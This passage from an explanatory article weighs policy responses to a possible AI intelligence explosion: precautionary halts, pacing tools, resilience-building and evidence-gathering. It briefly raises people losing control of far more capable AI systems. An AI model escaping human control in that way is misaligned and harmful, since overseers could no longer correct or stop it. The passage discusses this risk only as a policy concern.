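The case for precaution is strongest when missing an explosion would be far worse than a false alarm and proof would arrive too late. If a miss would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, even sceptics who put the chance of an explosion at 5 per cent should act. Opponents can reply that this reasoning would justify drastic action against almost any speculative catastrophe, if people assumed it would be bad enough. They can also argue that a long halt would delay medical advances or let less careful developers catch up, so a false alarm would do much more harm than it seems.

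On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies made a less drastic request in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This is mainly preparation. The tools would be useful if an explosion began, and developing them would be far less disruptive than a halt if it didn't.

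Verification tools alone would not persuade companies or governments to use them. Tom's Hardware had already written that rivals verifiably slowing down together was "obviously not going to happen." Calvin's list includes Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power, though Amodei answered that such deals were ordinary business and came before the call for pacing. Both objections concern the companies' incentives. Better verification would only partly help, because companies also have to want an agreement.

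### Waiting while building resilience

Governments can also postpone restrictions and prepare for powerful AI in the meantime. They can repair vulnerable software, improve defences against biological attacks and train people to evaluate models. Most of this would be useful even without an intelligence explosion. This approach also avoids false alarms, which could make people less willing to respond to a later warning.

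Resilience reduces M, so it can make waiting more reasonable. If better defences halved the loss from a missed explosion, someone with a cost ratio of 4 would need a probability of 33 per cent to justify a halt, up from 20 per cent. But defences against known attacks may do little if people lose control of systems far more capable than today's. Defences also take time to build, and faster progress leaves less time to build them.

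Waiting is easier to defend if someone uses the time to collect evidence that could change the decision. Mowshowitz, following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic's data and read METR's full report. A government that waits should also decide in advance which findings would end the wait, and by what date it will act if the evidence is still unclear. Otherwise it could treat each ambiguous result as a reason to wait for the next one.
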